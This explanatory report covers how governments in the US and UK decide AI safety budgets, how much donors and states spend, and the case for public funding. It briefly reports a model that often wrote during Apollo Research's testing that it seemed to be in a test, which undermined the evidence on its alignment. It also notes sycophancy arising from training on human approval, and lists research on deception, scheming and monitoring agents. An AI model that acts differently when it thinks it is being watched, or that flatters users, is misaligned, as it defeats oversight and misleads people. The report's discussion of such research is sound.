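# Persuading governments to fund AI safety research: arguments, evidence and timing

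## What AI safety research is and how governments decide to fund it

AI safety research studies how to prevent artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm. It includes alignment research, which aims to make AI systems reliably act as their developers and users intend; tests for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks; interpretability, the study of what happens inside a system as it produces an answer; and safeguards against misuse. Companies, charitable foundations and governments pay for this work. Advocates, scientists, companies and some officials have used letters, briefings and budget submissions to press governments to pay for more of it. Their success depends on the argument, but also on timing, because the few people who decide a budget line are open to persuasion for only part of the year.

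The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) is a list of AI safety research priorities with more than 100 contributors from companies, universities, government institutes and campaign groups. It groups the work into assessing risks, building safer systems, controlling systems once they are in use, and preparing society for failures and misuse, but omits research on AI policy.

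*Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback*, a well-known piece of alignment research, describes how OpenAI trained GPT-3 to follow instructions in 2022. Until then, the model simply continued whatever text it received. Long Ouyang and colleagues paid people to write good answers and to rank the model's attempts. They trained a second model to predict the rankings, then adjusted the first until its answers scored well with the second. Raters preferred the adjusted model to the original even when the original was more than a hundred times larger. But because people like to hear they are right, training on their approval can produce a model that flatters them. Bengio and colleagues list this tendency, called sycophancy, among the problems that still need research, since it can lead a chatbot to reinforce a user's harmful beliefs.

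Researchers often test models with uplift studies, which measure how much more a would-be attacker could do with a model than without it. Other tests look for bad behaviour, but the science behind them is weaker. When the testing organisation Apollo Research examined Anthropic's Claude 4.6, the model often wrote that it seemed to be in a test. According to Bengio and colleagues, Apollo concluded that its results were not reliable evidence of how well aligned the model was.

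Interpretability researchers try to get round that problem by examining a model's internal activity. In 2024 a team at Anthropic found a pattern of activity in one of its models that corresponded to the Golden Gate Bridge. When the team artificially strengthened the pattern, the model began to generate claims that it was the bridge. The team also found patterns linked to deception and to insecure computer code, which a safety inspector would want to monitor.

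### What gets counted together

Government money for AI safety may pay for the government's own staff to test models, grants to outside researchers, or protection against attacks that AI makes easier. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, tests models in-house and gives grants. Its parent ministry, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), reports that AISI has tested more than 30 of the most advanced models. AISI's £5 million Challenge Fund offered outside researchers up to £200,000 a project, according to SC Magazine UK's *Government Offers AI Development Research Fund*.

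Wider spending on AI security is usually the largest of these, and it can inflate a headline figure. After the British Budget of October 2026, *Budget Bytes*, from the trade association techUK, put the money for "AI security initiatives" at more than £415 million. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) lists the items: £165 million for biosecurity, £60 million for a "cyber shield", £70 million for a centre that finds software vulnerabilities, and £120 million for AISI. Only the AISI money, 29% of the total, goes to a body whose main job is to study and test AI models.

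The boundary is not exact. Bengio and colleagues include tools that help defenders patch software among their research priorities, so some of the other £295 million may pay for work they would include. But a biosecurity laboratory that uses AI to detect pathogens would be useful even if every AI system were safe, and a government that opens one has not funded the alignment research a campaigner asked for.

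### How the United States decides

The US fiscal year runs from October to September, and work on the president's budget starts about 18 months before the fiscal year begins. *Introduction to the Federal Budget Process* (Saturno 2023), a Congressional Research Service explainer, describes the sequence. Agencies send their proposed budgets to the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) in late summer or early autumn. OMB replies with a "passback" of changes, which agencies can appeal to its director and sometimes to the president. The president's request is due in Congress by the first Monday in February. Someone who wants a larger request should therefore talk to agency officials in spring and summer, and to OMB in autumn. After that, an agency has little room to ask for more, because a 1921 law bars it from submitting its own budget request to Congress.

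The administration's budget request does not bind Congress. For fiscal year 2027 the administration requested $853.9 million for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the measurement and standards agency that houses most of the government's AI testing expertise outside the security services. Congress had given NIST $1,847.1 million the year before, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2027 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)* (2026).

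An authorization is a law that creates or continues a programme and may set a spending level, but it provides no money. Saturno and Lynch (2023) point out in *The Appropriations Process* that Congress need not fund everything it authorizes, and that an authorized amount works as a ceiling under the rules of both chambers. Campaigners need to persuade the members and staff of the committees that write policy for the agency, and there is no fixed season for this. An authorization gives campaigners a legal basis for the programme and an argument for funding it the following spring, though they sometimes celebrate it as if it were a budget.

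The money comes from an appropriation. Each chamber has 12 appropriations subcommittees, one of which covers NIST and the National Science Foundation, the main federal funder of university research outside medicine. After the president's request arrives, the subcommittee holds hearings and invites requests from other members of Congress, who can ask for a sum for a named programme or for particular wording. Outsiders have the most people to approach at this stage because any member can file a request, though the subcommittee chair and the senior member of the other party matter most. The chair then produces a draft, often in spring, and the full committee amends it.

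On 21 April 2026, 26 organisations sent Congress a letter organised by one of them, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026). Addressed to the chairs and ranking members of the House Appropriations Committee and the relevant subcommittee, it requested more funding for NIST and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests advanced models. The following month the House Appropriations Committee (2026) recommended $1,299.8 million for NIST, $547.4 million less than the year before.

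Much of the detail is in report language, the written instructions that accompany a spending bill. Saturno and Lynch note that this text is not law unless the bill incorporates it, but that agencies tend to follow it. In its 2026 report, the House Appropriations Committee "directs" NIST to continue work on measuring wildfire risk and "encourages" it to promote voluntary standards. An agency can more safely ignore an encouragement than a directive. The wording can also make a figure a minimum or a maximum. The final agreement for fiscal year 2026, which Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations* quotes, gave NIST "no less than" $55 million for AI research and measurement, and "up to" $10 million of AI money for CAISI. A member can ask for wording of this kind without finding new money, so it is one of the easier things to request.

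The House and Senate must then agree on one text. The leaders of the two appropriations committees do most of the bargaining. Ending debate in the Senate normally takes 60 votes, so the minority party can influence the text. The 2026 bill for NIST passed both chambers by wide margins and became law on 23 January 2026, almost four months into the fiscal year it funded.

Such delay is normal. Congress has finished all its spending bills on time only four times since the 1970s, most recently for fiscal year 1997. Until it finishes, it passes a continuing resolution, which keeps agencies running, mostly at the previous year's level. Saturno and Lynch add that most such resolutions forbid agencies to start new programmes. This is a serious obstacle for a small, young field, because a programme that did not exist last year gets nothing, while an established laboratory can continue on last year's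 level of funding. Congress can make an exception for a named programme, called an "anomaly". OMB draws up a list of these and congressional leaders decide which to accept, so advocates need the support of one or the other in the weeks before a stopgap expires. They face stiff competition. The law firm Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026) reports that OMB's latest list included $2 billion for NASA's Moon programme and more than $20 billion for submarines.

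### How Britain decides

In Britain the decision lies almost entirely with ministers and civil servants. They make it mainly through the spending review, which sets each ministry's limits for several years and which the government has promised to hold every two years. The Institute for Government's *What is a spending review?* describes the steps. The chancellor, Britain's finance minister, writes to the other ministers with the government's priorities and invites bids. Treasury teams scrutinise the bids and send them back, often more than once. Each minister then negotiates with a Treasury minister, usually the chancellor's deputy, and the chancellor confirms the outcome in a settlement letter. An outsider does best to reach the ministry before it writes its bid, and after that the Treasury team that reviews it, because an item missing from the bid has little chance once ministers are negotiating.

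The annual Budget can add to a settlement. Anyone can send the Treasury a written submission, which should explain each proposal's rationale, costs, benefits and practicability. For the Budget of 28 October 2026, the Treasury closed the portal on 9 September, according to the tax information service Ross Martin. The Treasury minister Tomlinson (2025) told Parliament in *Budget November 2025* that the department does not publish submissions, so they stay private unless their senders release them.

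Each ministry then divides its settlement among its programmes. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported that the 2025 review gave DSIT £240 million for AISI. DSIT (2025) spread it at £60 million a year from 2026/27, which it said was enough to "maintain current operations". These allocations are more flexible than American ones. DSIT says it can carry a delayed project's money into a later year and cut back investments that perform poorly, and its ministers decide during the year where any underspend goes. A small proposal can therefore win funding between budget events.

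Parliament votes on the totals but seldom changes them. The Institute for Government cites a comparison of 36 countries that places Britain in the bottom quarter for legislative power over the budget. A British campaigner who wins over a hundred MPs has put pressure on ministers, which can help a good deal, but in the US, winning over one subcommittee chair may be enough to get a line in the spending bill.

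### Framing, policy windows and focusing events

Framing, the choice of which aspect of an issue to stress, is one of the factors political scientists use to explain why a request succeeds in one year and fails in another. A request for the same sum for model testing can stress extinction, jobs, child safety or competition with China. The Americans for Responsible Innovation letter stressed competition. It referred to America's "edge" and the administration's own AI plan, and mentioned risks to the public more briefly. That choice suited a Republican committee chair, but an official who funds testing for the sake of competitiveness may feel free to spend the money on work that has little to do with safety.

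A policy window is a short period in which a decision becomes possible. The idea comes from John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), a study of how issues reach the US government's agenda. Kingdon argued that problems, proposals and political moods develop largely independently, and that change comes when somebody joins all three. Some windows open unexpectedly, while others, such as the budget cycle, are predictable. In either case, the proposal has to be ready beforehand, because a window rarely stays open long enough to write one.

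A focusing event is a sudden, visible incident that moves a problem up the agenda. Thomas Birkland, who developed the concept in *After Disaster* (1997), studied hurricanes, earthquakes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. The public and officials learn of such an event at almost the same moment, which makes it hard to play down. Birkland found that focusing events do more to change policy where organised groups are ready to use them.

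Focusing events can get too much credit for funding decisions. Britain announced its AI security package on 24 October 2026. According to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, governments and companies had shut down websites two days earlier, after AI models uncovered critical flaws in the programming language PHP. The shutdown made the announcement look timely, but two days is too short to assemble a package with several new institutions and corporate partners. News that an OpenAI model had hacked an Australian government health website came out in September, early enough to have influenced the Treasury.

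### Judging whether the asking made a difference

Attribution means judging how far an advocate's effort caused a decision that the government might have taken anyway. Four questions help:

1. Did the request come before the decision, and early enough to affect it?
2. Does the decision match the request in amount and wording?
3. Do the officials who decided give the advocate credit?
4. What else could explain the outcome?

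Some of these answers are stronger evidence than others. Timing can disprove a claim but cannot prove it. A match between the request and the official text is more convincing when the request included something unusual, such as an odd sum or a distinctive phrase. Credit from officials is useful evidence, though politicians also thank people out of courtesy. The last question is the hardest to answer, and advocates have little reason to dwell on it.

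techUK asked for more AISI funding in its Budget submission, so it called the later decision to give AISI an extra £120 million "a welcome win". But any increase would have satisfied a request for more. The HM Treasury announcement includes praise from techUK's chief executive, which shows good relations between the two but not who persuaded whom. The September incident and the government's own wish to lead in AI security could also explain the increase. techUK may have helped, but the public evidence does not show that the money depended on its help.

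The test also needs a baseline. The House committee's figure for NIST in 2027 was 30% below the previous year's budget but 52% above the president's request. It was a defeat by the standard of the April letter, which asked for an increase. NIST's supporters may still have helped prevent a deeper cut, but finding out would require knowing what the committee would have done if nobody had written.

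## How much is spent on AI safety research and who pays

Private donors expect to commit about $1.8 billion to AI safety in 2026. Government programmes with known budgets total roughly $130 million a year, most of it British. AI companies also fund a great deal of safety research but seldom report how much they spend. The donors' total is the least reliable of these figures because it includes multi-year grants and some work that is not research.

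### Foundations and other private donors

The largest private funder is Coefficient Giving, an American grantmaker called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and "fieldbuilding" (training and other support for people entering the field). Coefficient Giving expected to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August alone.

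A commitment is a promise that may cover several years. The August post mentions $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. Redwood Research, which studies how to control untrustworthy AI systems, is to get more than $70 million over two years. Epoch AI, which tracks AI trends, is to get $68 million over three years. Researchers will therefore spend much of the money committed in 2026 in 2027 and later.

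The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest for grant seekers, estimates what the other donors give. Its estimates total roughly $550 million for 2025 and $1.8 billion for 2026, with some double counting because funders also give through one another. Its 2025 figure for Coefficient Giving, $400 million, is higher than the organisation's own because it counts two grant funds in full.

Two of the biggest increases in the bulletin are based on little evidence. Its figure for Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, rises from $60 million to $350 million. The running total on Longview's website rose by $177 million in the first half of 2026, and the bulletin doubles that to estimate the full year. Its figure for the OpenAI Foundation rises from nothing to $250 million, a guess based on $130 million of grants that also cover biosecurity, cybersecurity and young people's use of AI. Without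 these two donors, the 2026 total would be about $1.2 billion, still more than double the year before.

Spending on this scale is recent. The FTX Future Fund gave about $32 million to AI safety in 2022, then closed when the cryptocurrency exchange behind it went bankrupt. In 2023 Open Philanthropy spent about $46 million, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, financed by Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, spent about $30 million. The main funds' combined giving grew by an average of only $13 million a year over the decade to 2024. These older figures mainly cover work on catastrophic risks from advanced AI, so a wider definition of AI safety explains part of the later rise, but far from all of it.

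The balance between private and public money has shifted too. In 2023, Britain announced its first £100 million for what became AISI, which was more than those two funds gave to AI safety that year. By 2026, Coefficient Giving's grant to Resolution alone was about twice AISI's yearly budget.

### AI companies

A rough estimate put total 2023 spending on safety research at DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and the smaller company Conjecture at $32 million, with a range of $19 million to $54 million. It was calculated by multiplying guessed team sizes, between 5 and 40 people at each company, by about twice a typical salary. This leaves out most of the computing, which can cost more than the staff. The companies have since grown so much that the estimate is useful only as a historical figure.

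Better accounting would not settle how much is spent on safety research, because much of the work also has a commercial purpose. OpenAI's method of training GPT-3 on people's rankings was alignment research, but it also made the model easier to sell. A company could count such work as either safety or product development, and its safety budget would look larger or smaller depending on the choice. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder who runs the OpenAI Foundation's work on AI risks, credits companies with investing "substantial resources" in model safety but gives no figure.

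### Governments

Government budgets are easier to find but awkward to compare. Some are yearly and others cover a whole programme, and the money may pay for research, testing or both.

| Country or programme | Sum | Yearly or total | Mainly research or testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK: AISI | £60 million | Yearly, from 2026/27 | Both |
| UK: ARIA's Safeguarded AI | £59 million | Multi-year total, announced 2024 | Research |
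| US: CAISI | Up to $10 million | Yearly, fiscal year 2026 | Testing |
| Canada: AI Safety Institute | C$50 million | Five-year total, announced 2024 | Research |
| Australia: AI Safety Institute | A$29.9 million | Multi-year total, announced 2025 | Testing |
| EU: technical contract for the AI Office | About €9 million | Multi-year total, tendered 2025 | Testing |
| Singapore: Digital Trust Centre | S$50 million | Multi-year total, announced 2022 | Research |
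| Japan: AI Safety Institute | Not confirmed | | Testing |
| South Korea: AI Safety Institute | Not confirmed | | Both |

The multi-year totals are the sums governments first announced, and later budgets may have changed them. With those totals spread over three to five years and converted to dollars, all the funding in the table comes to about $130 million a year. Britain pays roughly three quarters of that, not counting the extra £120 million it promised AISI in October 2026.

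ARIA, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, is a British public body that funds high-risk research. Its Safeguarded AI programme looks for ways to prove mathematically that an AI system will stay within set limits. The EU row covers a single contract for help with testing general-purpose models, and the EU's research programmes pay for other relevant work. Singapore's centre also studies privacy and other kinds of digital trust, so S$50 million overstates its spending on AI safety. Japan and South Korea placed their institutes inside much larger public agencies, so the institutes' costs are hard to separate.

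Canada sends much of its money to universities. The research organisation CIFAR runs the Canadian institute's grants. In February 2026 it added four alignment projects, bringing its total to sixteen, through the Alignment Project, an international fund led by AISI. Each of the four new projects gets C$165,000 for one year and may get a second (Brooks, 2026, *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*). The first year therefore costs C$660,000, and the C$1 million in the headline presumably includes some extensions or support in kind.

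The US row leaves out university grants, such as the $20 million the National Science Foundation offered for AI safety research across 2023 and 2024. A quarter of that money came from Open Philanthropy.

News reports sometimes give much larger national totals. UA.News' *UK announces £600 million to counter AI threats*, relaying Channel NewsAsia, describes the British package of October 2026. The items it lists include £60 million to invest in companies that use AI in robotics and manufacturing, £18 million for a chip design academy and £30 million for mayors' local AI projects. AISI receives £120 million, only a fifth of the £600 million.

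### Public money beside company spending

Campaigners often compare public safety budgets with what companies spend to build AI. OpenAI forecasts that it will spend about $856 billion on computing power and infrastructure by the end of 2030, according to Channel NewsAsia's *OpenAI forecasts cash burn near $280 billion by 2030, FT reports*. Spread evenly over the five years from 2026, that is $171 billion a year, or about 1,900 times the combined budget of the two public institutes, AISI and CAISI, which is about $88 million a year at $1.30 to the pound.

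The ratio falls quickly as the definition of safety money widens:

| What counts as safety money | Yearly sum | OpenAI's computing spending per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| AISI and CAISI | $88 million | $1,900 |
| All the public budgets in the country table | About $130 million | $1,300 |
| The same, plus all of UKRI's AI money and NIST's AI research | About $700 million | $250 |
| The country table plus private donors' 2026 commitments | About $1.9 billion | $90 |

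The $250 figure makes governments look much better than they should. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), Britain's largest public research funder, has £1.6 billion for AI over four years. But "responsible and trustworthy AI" is only one of its six priorities, and the UK government's *Bold bet on AI to keep UK at forefront of science* gives no amount for it. The successes it lists include a system that finds faults on railway lines and a tool that analyses brain scans. Estimates of UKRI's safety spending could therefore range from nothing, if a campaigner wants to show neglect, to the full £1.6 billion, if a minister wants to look committed to AI safety.

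The figure for company spending can vary just as much. Adding the data centres of Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta would raise every ratio in the table. But OpenAI may spend less than it forecasts, since its plan assumes yearly revenue will grow from $36 billion to $350 billion by 2030. Most of its computing will also serve customers, which costs far more than studying a model. So even a ratio of 1,900 to 1 does not show how much safety research would be enough. The comparison is more useful for tracking a trend, provided the definitions stay the same. If company spending doubles in a year and a public budget rises by half, the public budget has fallen relative to company spending.

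### New fortunes from AI

Much of the incoming private money comes from shares in AI companies. The largest example is the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI. At the end of 2025 it held shares and rights to shares worth about $167 billion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). It gave about $41 million in grants that year, or about 0.025% of its holdings.

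The OpenAI Foundation's giving has since sped up. *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), from the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), reports that the foundation approved $1 billion in commitments over eight months and has paid out several hundred million dollars. Most of this is for causes other than AI safety, such as medical research. Zaremba describes more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience", which covers four areas including model safety, but does not say how much each area receives. An equal split would give model safety about $33 million.

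Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 created an even larger pool. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) describes three channels. The company put 5% of its shares, worth about $74 billion on 23 November, into a Public Benefit Fund. Employees have pledged shares worth roughly $23 billion, which Anthropic will match with about $53 billion. The seven co-founders have said they will give away 80% of their holdings, or $112 billion at the listing price, but the pledge is not binding.

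None of these donors has said what share will go to AI safety. Most of the Anthropic money that Canelakes lists as already committed is for other purposes, including $200 million for studying AI's effects on jobs and $150 million for a fellowship that places young workers in charities. Anthropic also gave $40 million in 2026 to Public First Action, but that money pays for campaigning for AI safeguards, not research. The timing is also uncertain, because many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, and some of the founders' shares may stay locked until November.

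The value of the gifts also moves with the share price. The company fund, the employees' pledges and the match were worth about $156 billion at $95 a share and $144 billion a few days later, when the price had fallen below $88. Stan (2026) warns more broadly, in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, that the groups that scrutinise AI companies increasingly depend on those companies' market value. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, had forecast about $40 billion a year in new American philanthropy, for all causes, if both Anthropic and OpenAI listed their shares. OpenAI has said it will not list in 2026.

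Coefficient Giving is itself financially exposed to Anthropic. Moskovitz was an early investor in the company, and *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, an Associated Press story carried by KSL, reports that he and Tuna moved their stake into a non-profit in 2025 so as not to profit personally. A fall in Anthropic's shares could still leave less money for research on its models.

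The amount of funding has changed more than the set of donors. The *AI safety funder bulletin* notes that, apart from the OpenAI Foundation, the big funders have supported the field for years, and that AI's new prominence has not yet attracted many large donors from outside. This may be starting to change. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* reports that in 2025 the organisation directed more than $200 million across all its causes from donors other than Tuna and Moskovitz's foundation, more than twice the previous year's amount.

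Some companies give computing instead of cash. In October 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia promised British researchers $50 million of computing a year for five years, through British cloud companies. The News International's *Nvidia pledges $250 million in compute resources to boost UK AI safety* lists Imperial College London and projects led by Oxford and University College London among the beneficiaries. This can help university groups, which struggle to pay for experiments on large models. But it cannot pay salaries, and computing with a market price of $50 million probably costs Nvidia much less to provide.

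### Researchers or money

So much money has been promised that the shortage may now be of people. Coefficient Giving says there are more promising projects than people to work on them, and that its giving is limited mainly by its own staff's time. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, its spring 2026 hiring appeal, estimated that a new grantmaker would direct more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. If a post stayed empty, the money would usually go unspent for another year. Too few people applied, and the organisation extended the deadline.

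Readers challenged the appeal, which came from an employer with a reason to stress its shortage of applicants. One reader named five organisations that could each use another $10 million, including METR and Apollo, which test AI models. The same reader said that the Survival and Flourishing Fund hires temporary evaluators, who allocate millions of dollars after a month or two of work. If that works, a lack of permanent staff should not delay so much funding.

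Coefficient Giving replied that good organisations might still lack funds for several reasons. Some are waiting for a grantmaker to review their case, which supports the claim of a staff shortage. Others want money from elsewhere to avoid depending on one donor. A third group could do useful work with more money, but not useful enough to meet Coefficient Giving's standard. This last group shows that money is still limited, because a funder with more than it could use would have no reason to turn them down.

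Research groups can grow quickly once they have funds. FAR.AI, a non-profit laboratory, secured more than $30 million in commitments during 2025. It planned to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30 within a year, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). That is fast for a laboratory, but Coefficient Giving's commitments are growing faster and are on course to almost triple between 2025 and 2026. People with an outstanding record have little trouble getting money. When Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician who won the Fields Medal, proposed an institute to draw top mathematicians into AI safety, Coefficient Giving approved $10 million twelve days after the first conversation.

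Money can still ease a shortage of researchers. Coefficient Giving encourages the groups it funds to offer higher salaries and budget for more computing, so they can compete with AI companies for staff and each researcher can run larger experiments. In the short run, though, higher pay mostly moves experienced researchers from one employer to another, and training new ones takes years.

For the large foundations, experienced people are now scarcer than money. Money is still short for a university group without ties to those foundations, where a Canadian grant of C$165,000 might pay for one or two junior researchers. Public institutes lack both, because they have small budgets and recruit from the same pool as the foundations' grantees. For example, Irving was AISI's chief scientist before taking charge of Resolution.

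## The case for public funding and the objections to it

Private donors have promised more money for AI safety than they can quickly spend, so a finance minister may reasonably ask why taxpayers should add to it. The usual case for public funding rests on four premises:

1. Safety knowledge is a public good, so companies produce too little of it.
2. More research can reduce serious harm from AI.
3. Governments can spend the money well.
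4. Public money adds to private money instead of replacing it.

Someone who doubts one of these may still favour public funding, but for a smaller sum or for different work.

### Do companies do too little?

A public good is something that one person can use without leaving less for others, and that its supplier cannot easily keep anyone from using. Clean air is a public good, and so is a published method for detecting deception in a model, since a rival company can copy it without paying. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025), in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, argue that companies and countries therefore tend to free-ride, leaving the cost to others. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) proposed a joint international research project partly because safety, as a public good, "may be underfunded by default".

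Regulators, customers and researchers all rely on standard tests of AI models, but few of them pay the people who build the tests. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) presents an economic model in which the builder receives only a fraction of a test's value to society. If a test costs $2 million to build and is worth $10 million to all its users together, a builder who captures 10% of that value receives only $1 million and has no commercial reason to build it. The shortfall grows as AI improves, because old tests become too easy and their replacements cost more to write.

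Companies would have reason to underinvest in safety research even if they could keep every finding secret, because much of the harm from AI falls on other people. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of sexual images made without the subject's consent, which harm the victim rather than the developer. It adds that a company delaying a release for more testing may lose customers to a less cautious rival.

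However, companies profit from products that work. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, gives the example of hallucinations, the false statements that chatbots present as fact. Companies already work hard on the problem because whoever eliminates it will win business. Trout expects competition to produce plenty of research on frequent failures that annoy customers, but much less on rare catastrophes. As evidence, he cites press reports of rushed safety tests, OpenAI's decision to disband its team on controlling future superhuman systems, and a survey in which 70% of machine learning experts wanted safety research to have a higher priority. More of them chose "much more" when the question left out everyday problems such as bias. This evidence suggests neglect but doesn't measure its extent, and it predates much of the companies' recent growth.

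*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) finds a similar split in a game-theoretic model of the industry. Businesses that build products on a language model compete on safety and generally invest more in it than would maximise the industry's profit. The company that supplies the model may invest too little because it is not fully paid for the benefits its safety work brings to others.

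The argument that safety research is a public good is strongest for research on rare disasters, shared tests and flaws in the underlying models. It is weak for research on making chatbots more reliable, because a grant may pay for work a company would have done anyway. Governments can also require the results of research they fund to be public, whereas a company can keep a safety method to itself.

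### Making companies pay

Even if companies do too little, taxpayers need not cover the difference. The companies create the risk and earn the revenue, so many people think they should pay, perhaps through a levy. The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, asks whether governments should tax GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models, and spend the proceeds on safety research. A levy changes who pays, but the government still chooses the projects, so the other three premises matter just as much. A levy also takes longer to arrange, because a legislature has to pass a new tax over the industry's objections, while an existing agency can award a grant from this year's budget. Universities and hospitals that buy GPUs would also pay unless the law exempts them.

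A mandate would instead make companies do the work. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) describes a proposal by the AI Futures Project, a research group, to set minimum shares of computing power for transparent safety research. Others have proposed reserving a third of AI research budgets for safety. Mandates could produce far more research than present public budgets, since the companies have the computers and the most advanced models. But the companies would choose the projects and, as OpenAI's work on GPT-3 showed, the same research can serve both safety and sales. Someone would have to check what counts as safety research, and a government could not do that without its own experts.

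Trout proposes compulsory insurance against catastrophes, ideally through an insurer that AI developers jointly own. This insurer would pay for a disaster at any of them, so it would have a reason to fund research that benefits them all. That would partly solve the free-rider problem without a grant programme. Trout works for an AI insurance company, which gives him an interest in the idea, but he still calls public grants "essential". He concedes that an insurer would not fund speculative new ways of building AI that have no bearing on its customers' existing products.

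### Does the research reduce harm?

A large risk does not justify research spending unless the research makes the risk smaller. Jones's model separates the two. It starts with the value that US agencies place on a life when they write safety rules, about $10 million. At that value, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's economic output per head. The best share of income to spend, *s*, then satisfies this equation:

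*s* / (1 − *s*) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The value of life is $10 million divided by what an average American consumes in a year, which is about 180. With what Jones considers cautious figures, multiplying effectiveness, the risk and the value of life gives 0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 0.018, so society should spend about 1.8% of its income on reducing the risk.

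Jones then ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions, including an extinction risk anywhere from zero to 2%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% of GDP in 65% of the simulations and zero in 33%, in which the risk was very low or money did little to reduce it.

The best budget is zero if the product of three numbers is less than 1: the share of the avoidable risk that spending a whole year's GDP would eliminate, the number of years before the danger arrives, and the value of avoiding that risk, measured in years of GDP. In Jones's main case, the product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. If spending were one-fifth as effective, the product would be 0.6, and even the first dollar would return less than it cost.

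The case therefore depends on how effective the spending is, which Jones had to assume. His model also covers any method of reducing the risk, not just research. It does show that a government can have reason to act even if it thinks disaster is unlikely. Gilson (2026), who interviewed Jones, puts 1% of US GDP at more than $310 billion a year, about 160 times what governments and private donors now spend on AI safety worldwide. The field could not absorb that much. But in the model the first dollars do the most good, so if large spending is worthwhile, a modest increase must be too, leaving aside whether to spend now or later.

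### What experts would do with $10 million

*Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025), which ended in March 2025, asked researchers what a realistic sum of money could achieve. It divided research on AI reliability and security into 105 areas and invited 515 researchers, many of them first authors on notable papers in those areas. The 53 who took part rated areas they knew on a scale from 1 to 5.

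Respondents rated an area's importance by how far they agreed that solving its main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm, defined as more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. They rated its tractability by how far they agreed that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two averages to get a score out of 25. These six areas came top:

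| Research area | Importance (raters) | Tractability (raters) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting new abilities as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| Testing for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| Testing for deception, scheming, awareness of being tested, and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
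| Testing for hacking ability | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |
| Finding hidden or unmeasured abilities | 4.38 (16) | 4.25 (16) | 18.59 |

The ranking means little where only three or four people rated an area. If one of the three people who rated the importance of forecasting had chosen 4 instead of 5, forecasting would have dropped from first place to third. The results for monitoring agents, which nine people rated, and finding hidden abilities, which 16 rated, are more reliable. Respondents' broad preference for practical testing and monitoring over theory is also more reliable than the ranking.

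Of the 53 respondents, 52 named at least one area they thought both important and tractable. That supports the premise that money can help, though many respondents work in the fields they were judging and might receive grants for that work. Only one respondent said they worked mainly for a government.

A finance ministry can also use the low tractability scores. Respondents rated controlling access to AI systems 4.75 for importance but only 2.75 for tractability, and protecting the supply chain for software and hardware 4.57 and 3.00. O'Brien and colleagues conclude that such work needs larger programmes lasting several years, so an agency with $10 million would do better to fund tests. They argue that governments are well placed to pay for the larger programmes.

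### Safety research that makes AI more powerful

Some safety research also speeds up the development of more capable AI, which Blomquist and colleagues call "safety-capability entanglement". OpenAI's training of GPT-3 on people's rankings is one example. One respondent to the 2025 survey had the same worry about the top-ranked area, forecasting which abilities will appear in a larger model. A regulator can use such a forecast as a warning, but a company can also use it to decide what to build next.

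Funders can reply that some safety projects are much less likely than others to advance AI capabilities. Testing a model for knowledge of biological weapons does little to improve it, and neither does monitoring an agent for signs of sabotage. Funders can also keep the most sensitive results private, but the research then loses some of its value as a public good. The objection is a good reason to examine each proposal for its effect on capabilities, but not to reject public funding altogether, because companies will pay for research that makes their models more powerful whether or not governments do.

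### Can governments spend the money well?

A public programme would be limited by the same shortage of experienced researchers that private funders face, because a bigger budget does not immediately create more of them. O'Brien and colleagues recommend scholarships, retraining and cheaper access to advanced models. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* suggested that a prestigious project with plenty of computing power could attract scientists who would otherwise work on something else. Both approaches would take time, which favours a budget that grows steadily over one that doubles in a year and then shrinks.

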